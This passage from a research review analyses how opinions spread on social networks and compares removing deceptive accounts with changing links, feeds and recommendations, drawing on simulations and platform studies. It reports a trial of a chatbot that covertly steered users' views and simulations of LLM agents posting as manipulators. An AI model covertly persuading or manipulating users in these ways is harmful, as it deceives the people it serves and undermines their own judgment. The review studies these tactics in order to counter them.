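| Likely range of that shift (95% interval) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even though users were paid for frequent use and the researchers added features halfway through to encourage talk about economics.

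The message also had little effect when it did get through. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved recipients by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark seems to persuade much less than an argument. Users whose earlier chats offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few, but did not change their views more.

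Covert persuasion also made its targets slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A campaign account that users can unfollow would face a similar trade-off between arguing forcefully and keeping its audience.

The trial tested an assistant, not accounts on a social network. Campaign accounts can bring up the economy without being asked, and they can make an idea look popular by agreeing with each other. But users have less reason to read a campaign's posts than answers to their own questions. A swarm's effect could therefore be larger or smaller than one percentage point.

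### Why these trials don't give a spreading rate

Persuasion trials give a rough estimate of the SIS model's loss rate, but not its spreading rate. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, typically ten months later, and found that AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If people lost the opinion at a constant rate, it would last about five months on average, with a range of three to seven months because of uncertainty in the later figure.

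Changes in opinion may fade faster at first. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, people discussed social media with a chatbot that took a favourable view of it. The effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks, which implies an average lifetime of about six weeks if it shrinks by the same proportion each week. These estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because they treat a shrinking average as if individuals had switched back, and because the topics differed.

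Neither trial measured how readily people pass an opinion on. Both assigned people to a conversation or a chatbot and then surveyed only those people's opinions, not their friends'.

Suppose a campaign directly converts 1% of users, and each convert persuades an average of R others before losing interest. By the same arithmetic as for resharing, the campaign wins 2% of users in all if R is 0.5, and 10% if R is 0.9. Velez and colleagues' trial would have produced the same result for either value of R, provided the participants didn't know one another.

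The resharing data don't fill the gap, because the estimate of 0.9 for Rally Forge concerns people who saw its posts, not people who came to believe them. Knowing how strongly AI persuades people doesn't fill it either. Someone who changes their mind after reading dozens of claims may become an enthusiastic advocate, or may not remember enough of the claims to convince a friend.

To measure R, researchers could let randomly chosen people talk to a persuasive AI and then survey their friends who had not talked to it, much as Airoldi and Christakis measured the spread of health advice in Honduras. A rough calculation suggests this is feasible if persuasion spreads strongly between friends, but not if it spreads weakly. Suppose an open conversation converts 21 of every 100 participants, each participant has ten friends, and each convert persuades one friend. Opinion among the friends would shift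 by about two percentage points, which a survey of about 18,000 friends would probably detect. If only one convert in ten persuaded a friend, the shift would be 0.2 points, and the survey would need more than a million friends to detect it.

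## In the models, does changing links beat removal?

In Lenti and Ruffo's simulations, adding links to pro-vaccination pages did far more than removing anti-vaccination pages. But cutting links to anti-vaccination pages worked about as badly as removing the pages, so the advantage applies to adding links, not to changing links in general. The simulations also compared unequal amounts of each measure. A short calculation shows that adding links works better than removal when the campaign already has more links to undecided users than its opponents do, and worse when it has fewer.

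### Six interventions on the Facebook network

Lenti and Ruffo altered the 2019 page network before each run and then let the news spread as usual. Four interventions added links and two took something away.

| Intervention | What changes | Largest amount tested |
|---|---|---|
| Random linkage | Random pages start recommending pro-vaccination pages | 4,000 links |
| Neutral linkage | Random undecided pages do so | 4,000 links |
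| Neutral popular linkage | Undecided pages do so, mostly those with many followers | 4,000 links |
| Neutral influent linkage | Undecided pages do so, mostly those with many links | 4,000 links |
| Link removal | Undecided pages stop recommending anti-vaccination pages | 1,833 links, which is all of them |
| Page removal | Random anti-vaccination pages disappear | 317 pages, which is all of them |

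Adding about 1,200 links, a 16% increase, won at least 75% of the undecided for the pro-vaccination side in every model. Results were very similar for all four ways of choosing which pages the new links came from. Removing half of the anti-vaccination pages, or half of the links to them, did not prevent an anti-vaccination win in the three-state voter and bilingual models.

Lenti and Ruffo's explanation is that removal leaves the pro-vaccination pages as far from undecided users as before. In the bilingual model, where whole communities convert together, a small intervention could turn a near-total anti-vaccination win into a near-total pro-vaccination one.

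The paper calls censorship "absolutely ineffectual", which is too strong. Removing every anti-vaccination page would prevent an anti-vaccination win, though the paper's doubt that anyone could do this is reasonable. Its conclusion also refers to removing half of the "contents", but the simulations removed pages and links, not posts.

In the SIS model, the 75% figure is presumably a share of the undecided pages that had taken a side. It can't be a share of all undecided pages, because with the settings used here (β = 0.4 and μ = 0.2), even a page that consulted only committed neighbours would be on a side only 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds, of the time. Lenti and Ruffo tested the interventions with only this pair of values, although their earlier runs covered 45 pairs.

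Removing all 1,833 links from undecided pages to anti-vaccination pages left the links that ran the other way. Anti-vaccination pages could therefore still influence some undecided pages, because one time in five a page consults the pages that link to it.

### Why the better measure depends on who is ahead

Suppose a user follows *a* campaign accounts and *p* opposing accounts, all of them zealots. Under the voter rule, the user holds the campaign's opinion with long-run probability *a*/(*a* + *p*), the same ratio as in a fully mixed population.

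1. Adding one opposing link changes the probability to a/(a + p + 1). The fall is a/[(a + p)(a + p + 1)], or roughly a/(a + p)².
2. Removing one campaign link changes it to (a − 1)/(a + p − 1). The fall is p/[(a + p)(a + p − 1)], or roughly p/(a + p)².
3. Adding therefore works better when a is larger than p, and removing works better when p is larger than a.

These approximations hold for small changes. If m links can be added or removed, adding works better exactly when a is larger than p + m.

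| Campaign accounts | Opposing accounts | Links changed | Before | After adding | After removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

In the first row, the user still follows five campaign accounts after the removals, and each now gets a larger share of the user's attention. In the last row, one removal halves the campaign's presence, while an eleventh opposing account makes little difference. The middle row shows that complete removal wins however far ahead the campaign was.

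Only the ratio of campaign links (a) to opposing links (p) matters, so halving the campaign's links has the same effect as doubling the opposing ones. For the user with ten campaign accounts and two opposing ones, removing five campaign links or adding two opposing links brings the probability to 0.71. Adding links takes fewer changes here because the user has few opposing links to double and many campaign links to halve.

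In the extreme case, a user has ten campaign links and no opposing links. Removing nine of the campaign links leaves the probability at 1, while adding one opposing link lowers it to 0.91. Many undecided Facebook pages may have been in this position, since the pro-vaccination pages were mostly linked to one another. This probably explains much of Lenti and Ruffo's result, although their models differ from the ordinary voter model and the formula can't reproduce their percentages.

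### Were the amounts comparable?

The comparison between adding 1,200 links and removing half the old ones was probably quite uneven. If the network's 7,484 links were placed at random, about 470 would run from undecided pages to pro-vaccination pages. The real number is probably lower, given how separate the pro-vaccination pages were. Adding 1,200 links from undecided pages would then give them at least 3.5 times as many links to pro-vaccination pages as before.

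Under the ratio rule, multiplying the opposing links by 3.5 is equivalent to removing about 70% of the campaign's links. A fairer test would therefore compare the 1,200 additions with removals of 70% or more. The simulations included removals that large, but the text gives results only for 50%.

The simulations also assumed that every change took no effort. A platform can delete a page or cut a link on its own, but it can't make a parenting page recommend a health agency. If one suggestion in a hundred led to a new link, 1,200 links would require 120,000 suggestions. The page administrators who accepted would probably be those already inclined to trust vaccines, whereas the simulations chose pages regardless of whether their administrators would agree.

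The models also omit the drawbacks of deletion, such as mistakes, appeals and the anger of people who lose a page they liked. Because the simulations don't quantify the drawbacks of each measure, they can show how much of each would be enough but not which one a platform should choose.

### Removal and the epidemic threshold

In the SIS model, removing the campaign's accounts makes the opinion die out only if its spreading rate is below the epidemic threshold. Above it, the platform would also have to change the links between users or how readily the opinion passes along them.

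Cutting links between users can raise the threshold, but how much it rises depends heavily on which links are cut. In the earlier example of 9,900 accounts with 10 links each and 100 hubs with 200 each, the threshold for β/μ was 0.024, so an opinion with β/μ = 0.05 survives.

- Cutting 23% of all links at random raises the threshold only to about 0.031, so the opinion survives.
- Cutting three quarters of the hubs' links removes about the same number of links but raises the threshold to between 0.08 and 0.09, so the opinion dies out.
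- Random cuts would have to remove about 54% of all links to achieve the same end.

The targeted cuts work because hubs have such a large effect in the threshold formula. Lenti and Ruffo cut links and removed pages only at random, so their simulations don't show how well a platform could do by choosing its targets carefully.

But the links in this example connect ordinary users. Cutting a campaign page's links to its followers doesn't change the threshold if the page follows nobody. Raising the threshold could therefore mean restricting conversations between real people, which is much harder to justify than deleting a fake account.

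Adding links between ordinary users can't raise the threshold and often lowers it, because the opinion can also spread along the new links. The advice from the Facebook simulations is the opposite because Lenti and Ruffo's new links led to committed opponents, who can't catch the campaign's opinion. The evidence here supports connecting people to reliable sources, but not simply adding more connections between people.

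### When the campaign replaces its accounts

In Lenti and Ruffo's model, removed pages never come back. But a campaign that runs on AI-generated accounts can replace the ones it loses, so the number of live accounts settles at the creation rate multiplied by the average lifetime. If operators create 20 accounts a day and each lasts 50 days on average, the number settles at 1,000.

A single purge has only a temporary effect. If the platform deletes half of these accounts and then returns to its usual practice, the campaign makes up half of the loss in about 35 days. If the platform instead detects accounts faster and cuts their average lifetime to 25 days, the campaign falls to 500 accounts and stays there unless it doubles its creation rate.

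Even creating accounts twice as fast doesn't restore the audience, because new accounts start without followers. Suppose each account gains two followers a day, and the platform is equally likely to delete it on any day.

| Accounts created per day | Average lifetime | Live accounts | Average followers | Total follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 days | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 25 days | 500 | 50 | 25,000 |
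| 40 | 25 days | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| 80 | 25 days | 2,000 | 50 | 100,000 |

The total number of follows varies with the square of an account's lifetime, because shorter lifetimes mean fewer active accounts and fewer followers for each. Halving the lifetime therefore cuts total follows by three quarters, and the operators must create four times as many accounts to compensate, so cheap accounts weaken removal less than the number of active accounts alone would suggest.

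This advantage disappears if the campaign doesn't have to build an audience. Operators might hijack established accounts, or rely on outsiders to reshare their posts, as the most widely seen deceptive networks of 2020 did. If an outsider reshares a new account's posts on its first day, deleting the account on the second may be too late to stop them from spreading.

### When the campaign keeps gaining links

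A campaign can also win new followers while the platform is adding links for the other side. Suppose a user follows two campaign accounts and ten opposing ones, then gains three campaign links and one opposing link each month. The campaign's long-run share starts at 17% and rises to 63% after a year, when the user follows 38 campaign accounts and 22 opposing ones.

Five extra opposing links at the start would have reduced that figure only to 58%. If nobody drops any links, the campaign's share moves towards 75% whatever the starting numbers, because three out of every four new links lead to the campaign. The campaign's share falls only if the opposing links grow by a larger percentage than the campaign's, for example by more than 10% in a month when the campaign's links grow by 10%.

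People drop links and accounts disappear, so each side's number of links settles at the rate it gains them multiplied by how long they last. Because only the ratio between the sides matters, halving the lifetime of campaign links has the same eventual effect as doubling the rate at which opposing links form. A platform could sensibly do some of each, starting with whichever is cheaper.

The real anti-vaccination pages kept gaining links to undecided pages, so Lenti and Ruffo's 1,200 new links might lose their effect unless more are constantly added, just as removals lose theirs unless they continue.

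### Weakening links instead of cutting them

A platform can also hide some of an account's posts from some of its followers (shadow banning). *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning* (Chen and Zaman, 2024) simulates a platform that decides every day how much of each user's content to hide from each follower.

Opinions in Chen and Zaman's model run from 0 to 1. A post moves a follower 0.3% of the way towards the poster's opinion, but only if the two are within 0.1 of each other. They tested the method on two samples of 30,000 Twitter users, one from the 2016 US election and one from the yellow-vest protests in France. The platform could hide an average of 5% of the content across links, though it could block individual links completely.

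After a simulated year, a policy designed to raise the average opinion left it 9% higher in the election network than it would otherwise have been, and 12% higher in the French one. Allowing the platform to hide more than about 10% didn't raise it further. But limiting the reduction on any single link to less than half made the policy almost useless, so the effect came from reducing a small number of links almost to zero.

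Changing links gives a platform finer control than removing accounts. Suppose a user with opinion 0.5 has one follower at 0.4 and another at 0.6. The user's posts pull the first follower up and the second down. To raise the average opinion, the platform can block only the link to the second follower. Deleting the account would also remove the upward pull on the first.

The same precision makes abuse hard to detect. In the French network, a policy meant to increase support for the yellow vests initially restricted supporters at nearly three times the rate of opponents. Anyone who counted restricted accounts would have concluded that the platform was biased against the movement. Chen and Zaman recommend checking which way the blocked links would have moved opinions.

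These results show that small changes to exposure could matter, but they don't compare shadow banning with deletion. The simulated platform had exact data on every user's current opinion and on who was influencing whom, while a real platform would have to estimate both. The simulations also didn't include campaign accounts that could be replaced. Shadow banning only hides existing posts, so it can't move opinions beyond the range already in the network.

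### Replacing recommendations

Rewiring replaces one link with another. *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring* (Coupette, Neumann and Gionis, 2023) applies it to recommendations between videos and between news articles, so the links connect pieces of content rather than people.

A simulated viewer follows recommendations from one item to the next and may stop after each. With a 5% chance of stopping, the viewer sees 20 items on average. Every item has a harm score, and the aim is to reduce the total harm viewers encounter across all starting points.

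Replacing a recommendation reduces that total by roughly the product of three numbers: how often viewers reach the item that makes the recommendation, how likely they are to follow it, and how much more harm they encounter afterward with the old recommendation than with the new one. Suppose viewers reach a video 1,000 times and follow one of its recommendations 19% of the time. If the old recommendation leads to an average of six harmful views and the new one leads to an average of one, the change prevents about 950 harmful views (1,000 × 0.19 × 5).

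In a network of 40,415 YouTube videos with five recommendations each, 100 well-chosen replacements, or about one recommendation in 2,000, halved the exposure. The new recommendations were at most 5% less relevant than the old ones by the researchers' measure.

The position of the replaced links was crucial. Random replacements did poorly, even though each one had to reduce exposure. Replacing the worst recommendations on the most visited videos worked almost as well as the full method. It was less effective to start from the most harmful destinations, because few people reached them from popular videos.

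The method was much less effective on news articles. Links there reflected similarity between texts, harmful and harmless articles were well mixed, and no article dominated as the most popular videos did. The anti-vaccination pages on Facebook were also scattered among undecided pages, so a few replacements might achieve less there than on YouTube.

Coupette and colleagues also worked out when a simple deletion or addition would help. Deleting a recommendation reduces exposure only if that recommendation leads to more harm than the average of those that remain. Adding one normally helps if it leads to less harm than the existing average. This matches the voter calculation, in which removing one option achieves little when nearly all of the remaining ones are bad. They did not test deletions or additions in their experiments, and the model measures what people would see rather than what they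 would believe.

### Can new links backfire?

The case for adding links assumes that seeing an opposing view sometimes persuades people and never pushes them further from it. *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) instead starts from the possibility that such contact can either bring opinions together or push them further apart.

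In their model, recommending people who already share many contacts produced networks prone to polarisation. Connecting people from different parts of the network moderated opinions when some users were drawn towards the other side and others moved away from it. A typical "people you may know" feature favours shared contacts, so it would be a poor way to add the links that Lenti and Ruffo recommend.

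The voter formula gives a rough idea of how much backfire matters. Suppose a new opposing link backfires with probability b, in which case it acts like one more campaign link. On average, the link helps only if b is less than the campaign's current share, a/(a + p).

For the user with ten campaign accounts and two opposing ones, a new link helps on average unless it backfires more than 83% of the time, and five additions are better than five removals as long as fewer than 43% backfire. For the user with two campaign accounts and ten opposing ones, new links do harm on average if more than 17% backfire. New links are therefore safest for users whom the campaign already dominates, provided those users aren't also the most likely to react against a new link.

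### Tests with language-model agents

In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) tested several defences in a network of language-model agents. The agents wrote posts, read posts from the accounts they followed, and reported their opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. Most runs used GPT-4.1-mini, on networks taken from Twitter and Reddit and on an artificial network.

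Six agents acted as manipulators, posting as often as possible and holding fixed opinions at whichever extreme they already leaned towards. Their goal was to widen the range of opinions, not to win undecided users for one side. They did the most damage when distributed across communities, which fits the earlier evidence for spreading seeds out.

The defences included versions of both adding and removing:

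- Every agent gained extra links from randomly chosen accounts it had not followed.
- Agents ignored half of the posts from accounts with opinions beyond 0.5 in either direction.
- Agents saw neutral posts, or random earlier posts, alongside the usual ones.
- All agents became more active.
- Selected agents became moderators, who either stayed neutral or argued against the dominant view around them.

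The defences generally reduced polarisation compared with an undefended network, but not to the level without manipulators. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues don't rank extra links against filtering, but they single out the increase in activity as having a notable effect because it kept the manipulators from dominating the conversation.

Greater activity by ordinary agents dilutes the manipulators' influence, as new opposing links do in the voter model. If 94 ordinary agents have an activity level of 0.1 and six manipulators have a level of 1, the manipulators write 39% of all posts. Raising the ordinary agents' level to 0.3 cuts that share to about 18%, with no posts deleted or links changed. However, a real platform can't easily make the quiet majority post three times as often, and the operators could respond by adding accounts.

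Moderators who argued against the dominant view generally did better than neutral ones when manipulators had already polarised the network. Without manipulators, these opposing moderators could increase polarisation by introducing extreme opinions to fairly moderate agents. A platform that misjudged whether a campaign was under way could therefore make polarisation worse.

The experiment is only a limited test of changing links against removal. Its network stayed fixed during each run, and no defence deleted the manipulators or cut their links. Each result is an average of ten runs, and the agents may not react to posts as people do. The filter also reduced extreme posts from both sides, including those of genuine users. A more direct test would remove manipulators at a set rate in one set of runs, allowing them to return without followers, and put the same budget into new links in another.

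## On real platforms, what have removal and exposure changes achieved?

On real platforms, removal has worked best when a company removed an organisation's core members all at once, and worst when it removed only part of a popular movement. Experiments that changed people's feeds altered what they saw, sometimes a great deal, but barely moved their attitudes. None of these studies compares removal with link changes using equal resources. Researchers have also mostly judged removal by what people view, post and share, but feed changes by how people answer surveys.

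### Facebook's vaccine removals

The closest real test of Lenti and Ruffo's page removals began in November 2020, when Facebook deleted one of its largest anti-vaccination pages. It then banned false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and, in February 2021, about vaccines in general. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) followed 216 public pages and 100 public groups until February 2022. They used the year before the policy to project what would have happened without it.

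By the end, 37 of the 114 anti-vaccination pages and 28 of the 92 anti-vaccination groups were gone, a little under a third of each. The table shows how far activity differed from the projections, with 95% intervals for engagement (likes, comments, shares and other reactions).

| | Posts | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccination pages | −51% | −27% (−72% to +90%) |
| Pro-vaccination pages | −28% | −22% (−31% to −12%) |
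| Anti-vaccination groups | −68% | +33% (+5% to +69%) |
| Pro-vaccination groups | +15% | +9% (−3% to +23%) |

The anti-vaccination groups had a third as many posts as projected but more total engagement than projected, so each post got about four times the projected engagement. People who wanted such posts seem to have reacted more to those that were left, which fits the idea that attention is scarcer than content. A simulation by Broniatowski and colleagues also matched the data best when removals moved demand to the surviving pages and groups instead of reducing it.

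The result for pages is much less certain. Broniatowski and colleagues report no significant change in engagement, but the interval includes a fall of more than half. The first vaccines also arrived just as the policy began, so interest in vaccines would probably have risen anyway. The comparison with pro-vaccination pages only partly accounts for this, since a new vaccine may have increased engagement more among opponents than among supporters.

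After the removals, links between anti-vaccination pages became much rarer, but the pages still formed one connected cluster. Broniatowski and colleagues also looked for pairs of pages or groups that repeatedly posted the same link within 33 seconds of each other, a sign of coordination. Such pairs became less than half as common as projected, and the network they formed split into pieces, but new groups then reconnected the pieces.

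Lenti and Ruffo's simulations leave out this kind of repair, so they may overestimate how well page removal works. The Facebook data fit their finding that removing half of the anti-vaccination pages was not enough. But the data don't show which side won undecided users, because Broniatowski and colleagues followed committed pages and groups. A like on an anti-vaccination post may come from someone who has held that view for years.

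### Two verdicts on Twitter's removals

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts within days. McCabe, Lazer and colleagues studied the effects in a panel of 599,686 American users (*Nature*, 2024). According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, the 1,361 panel members who lost their accounts had shared 24% of the panel's misinformation. Removing them would have cut the total by about a quarter even if nobody else had changed their behaviour.

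Users who had followed the removed accounts shared less misinformation afterwards, and some heavy spreaders left by choice. The number of panel members who shared material from the QAnon conspiracy theory fell from about 650 to 200 in two weeks, according to George Washington University's *New Study Finds Banning Fake News Traffickers Online Improved Public Discourse*.

Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, report that the researchers could not reliably estimate how much of this the removals caused, because the attack and the news coverage of it happened at the same time as the removals.

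Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reached a far less favourable conclusion in a longer study, *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They analysed over 400 million tweets about vaccines from February 2020 to December 2022 and sorted the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom.

After the January removals, the odds that a vaccine tweet came from the community that included President Trump's account fell 86% below the projection. But neighbouring communities grew over the next two years. The odds that a vaccine tweet came from right-wing influencers rose to 3.6 times the projection, and the odds for right-wing commentators rose to 2.7 times. Vaccine-sceptical communities' share of all vaccine tweets rose from about 25% to about 60%.

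Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020 and introduced bans for repeat offenders in March 2021. Between those dates, the most prominent American sceptics produced a much smaller share of tweets than projected, and their retweets per follower fell by 7%. After the bans were introduced, their share was still below the projection, but their retweets per follower were 40% above it. Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that removing content had limited efficacy and that removing accounts appears to have been counterproductive.

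That conclusion about accounts is too strong for the evidence. The projections rest on a ten-month period, and for almost all of it no COVID-19 vaccine was available. Once vaccines were available, their supporters would also have had less and less reason to tweet about them, so the sceptics' share could have grown even if sceptics tweeted no more than before. A second analysis links outcomes to the number of removals each month, but a platform removes more when there is more to remove. The researchers describe the results as associations.

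The two studies are compatible because removal can silence the targeted accounts and calm their followers for some weeks while similar accounts gradually take over the audience.

### Removing an organisation's core at once

*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) provides the best evidence that removal can work. Thomas and Wahedi were at Meta, so they could see what individual users viewed. In six operations, Facebook removed the known core members of hate organisations, several hundred accounts each time. Facebook acted when investigators had enough evidence, regardless of what the audience was doing, so Thomas and Wahedi could compare audiences that had just lost an organisation with those about to lose one.

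The sample contained 26,359 people who had seen or interacted with the organisations' posts. Before the removals, they viewed an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day. Afterwards, they viewed nearly half a post less a day, or about 10%. They also saw less hateful content from everyone else, so they weren't finding a substitute. The removals had a smaller effect on what they wrote, as they posted slightly less hateful content but it made up the same share of everything they posted.

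The effect depended on how close users had been to the organisation. Those who had seen little of its content viewed and posted less hate. The quarter who had seen the most viewed and posted more at first, but cut back within about two months. The loosely attached users are the closest equivalent here to undecided users, so the result is encouraging for a platform that wants to protect them.

Removing the hate organisations may have worked better than the vaccine removals because all the leaders disappeared together. Thomas and Wahedi argue that this leaves nobody to help returning members find one another. Facebook left about two thirds of the anti-vaccination pages and groups in place. The hate organisations also seem to have pushed material at people who weren't looking for it, whereas many people were looking for claims about vaccines.

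A deceptive network with a few operators and an audience that didn't seek it out probably resembles the hate organisations more than the vaccine movement. If so, a platform should map the whole network before it acts, although waiting gives the campaign more time. The evidence covers only six operations and about ten weeks, and outsiders can't check the results because Meta doesn't share the individual data.

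### How delay weakens removal

In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025), Truong, Kim and colleagues measured how long illegal posts stayed up in the European Union in 2024. They estimated average delays of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. They then simulated a wide range of delays in SimSoM, the model of competing messages described earlier.

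In the simulations, removing illegal content after an average delay of nine hours or less eliminated at least 95% of it from people's feeds. With an average delay of one day, views fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference.

A simple calculation shows why the speed of removal matters. Suppose that views of a post tail off exponentially, with the average view coming one day after publication. Suppose also that the platform takes an average of τ days to remove a post, with an equal chance of removal at every moment the post is up. Removal then prevents 1/(1 + τ) of the views, which is half of them with an average delay of one day, 14% with six days and 3% with 31 days. In SimSoM, fast removal prevents a larger share because it also prevents reshares.

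These delays can't be applied directly to political campaigns. Over 90% of the YouTube cases were copyright violations, and YouTube's average delay for hate speech was 12 days. The effect of delay on exposure also comes from a simulation.

Responding faster to complaints may not help much. Platforms report that they usually act within 24 hours of a notification, so Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone notices the post. Whole networks can also go unnoticed. Meta discovered some of the deceptive networks in Appel and colleagues' study only after the 2020 election.

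### Return and migration

Users removed from one platform can move to another. Parler, a small platform popular with the American right, went offline for over six weeks in early 2021. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) studied the effects using panels that tracked the online activity of 112,705 people. Users spent more time on other fringe platforms such as Gab and Rumble, and total activity on fringe platforms rose.

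People who move to other platforms may also become more extreme. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites an analysis in which users banned from Twitter and Reddit were more active on Gab and posted more toxic content there. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, found that conspiracy communities withstand bans better than other communities do.

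But people who move to another platform usually lose much of their audience. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that attention to banned influencers fell across the internet. It also criticises earlier migration studies for counting posts but not views. Someone who posts twice as often to a tenth of the audience, for example, would get a fifth of the views.

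Migration is probably a smaller problem for undecided users than it looks, because they have little reason to follow a banned account to a platform they have never used. The greater risk is that posts on the platform they do use still link to such platforms. Broniatowski and colleagues found that after Facebook's policy began, posts in anti-vaccination pages and groups linked to BitChute, Rumble and Gab about three times as often as before.

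Return to the same platform is more important for AI-run campaigns, because their operators can easily open new accounts. Thomas and Wahedi found no sign that the hate organisations had rebuilt their influence within the study period, but they inferred this from the audience's behaviour and did not track new accounts. None of these studies measured how quickly a replacement account regains the original's followers, which the earlier calculations suggest is crucial.

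### Changing what people see

Researchers can randomly assign users to a changed feed, which gives feed experiments a big advantage over the removal studies. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced what 23,377 people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third during the 2020 US election. These people saw more from the other side and less uncivil language. Their answers on eight measures, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims, did not measurably change.

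Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. By the end, they also knew less about the news, but their political opinions had not detectably changed.

Removing reshares could nevertheless greatly reduce a deceptive campaign's audience. Without reshares by outsiders, the marketing firm Rally Forge would have had an audience about 90% smaller on Facebook in 2020. Facebook would not have needed to find the firm's accounts first, but everyone else's reshares would have disappeared too.

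A limit on forwarding is a milder version. In April 2020, WhatsApp began limiting users to sending messages that had already been forwarded many times to one chat at a time, instead of five. It soon reported a 70% fall in the number of such messages. Suppose everyone who forwards a message uses the full limit. The change then cuts R, the number of further people each viewer brings in, to a fifth. If R was 0.9, the total audience shrinks from ten times the direct audience to 1.2 times. However, WhatsApp's figure has no control group and doesn't show how many people saw the messages or believed them.

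More recent experiments have found small effects on attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment in which a browser extension reordered people's feeds on X without removing any posts. For some users it moved up posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and for others it moved them down. On a 100-point scale, feelings towards the other party became about two points cooler in the first group and two points warmer in the second.

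The longest test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), included 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X and ran for six months around the 2024 election. It compared normal feeds with five alternatives. Some moved constructive posts up or hostile ones down, some replaced political posts with others meant to appeal across party lines, and one inserted news from 95 credible outlets.

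On average, the five alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. They had no effect on news knowledge or support for political violence. The alternative that added news, which is the closest to giving people links to reliable sources, was one of two that significantly reduced hostility on their own.

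This is weak evidence that feeds change minds. Only three of ten main outcomes changed, and the final survey received 3,739 responses, so fewer than half of the users can have answered it. More importantly, people can like the other party a little more without changing their view of a policy or a vaccine. Most participants also probably had firm party loyalties, unlike undecided users facing a new issue.

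### Why individual trials may miss part of the effect

Experiments that change one person's feed could underestimate what the same change would do across a platform. Suppose opinions spread by the voter rule and everyone follows 100 ordinary users, one campaign account and one rival account, so opinion is evenly split. If a researcher hides the campaign account from a single user, that user's long-run chance of holding the campaign's opinion drops only from 50% to 49.5%, because the 100 ordinary contacts are still evenly split. Hiding the account from everyone would eventually eliminate the campaign's opinion.

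Stray and colleagues also expect larger effects if a platform made such changes for everyone, partly because people who write posts would adapt to the new ranking. How much larger depends on how much people copy one another, which none of these trials measured. If people hardly copy one another, the effect of a platform-wide change would be close to the small effects in the trials. A platform could find out by changing feeds for entire towns or groups of friends and comparing them with groups whose feeds stayed the same.

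### Do people notice added links, and can they backfire?

Adding a link doesn't guarantee that opinions will spread along it. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. The offers changed which news sites people visited. People who saw more news from the opposing side came to view the opposing party less negatively, but their political opinions did not change.

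Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets with opposing views, even when people had subscribed to those outlets. In Lenti and Ruffo's simulations, a new link to a pro-vaccination page works like any other link. On a real platform, it may not have the same effect unless the ranking system also shows users the page's posts.

The reverse can happen too, when a change in ranking creates new links. Gauthier and colleagues switched users of X between its algorithmic and chronological feeds. As Stray and colleagues note, hostility between parties did not change. But some opinions shifted to the right among users switched to the algorithmic feed, and they did not shift left among users switched away from it. This is probably because users followed new accounts the algorithm showed them and kept following them afterwards. A temporary change to a feed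 can therefore have lasting effects through the links it creates.

The best-known evidence of backfire comes from *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018). Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that shared messages from politicians, media and other voices on the opposing side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could be due to chance.

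Exposure to opposing views can therefore backfire, though it doesn't usually seem to. Levy's participants became less hostile, and Nyhan and colleagues increased exposure to the other side without measurable harm. One difference is that Bail and colleagues paid partisans to read political messages from opponents, whereas Levy let people choose whether to accept an ordinary news subscription. If this difference explains the results, platforms would do better to offer links than to impose them, and to choose sources that don't read like the other side's campaign messages.

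### Could anyone compare removal and link changes at equal cost?

We can't tell from the field studies whether a platform should spend money on removal or on changing links. Thomas and Wahedi say they can't compare removal with other measures, such as labelling hateful posts or replying to them. Even comparing effect sizes would mean little, because a reduction of half a hateful post per day can't be converted into a 1.5-point change in how people feel about a party.

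Removal and feed changes also have side effects for different people. When Facebook acted against vaccine misinformation, 12 of the 102 pro-vaccination pages in the sample also disappeared, some perhaps by mistake. Feed changes affect everyone a little. In Stray and colleagues' trial, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, and they reported slightly worse experiences.

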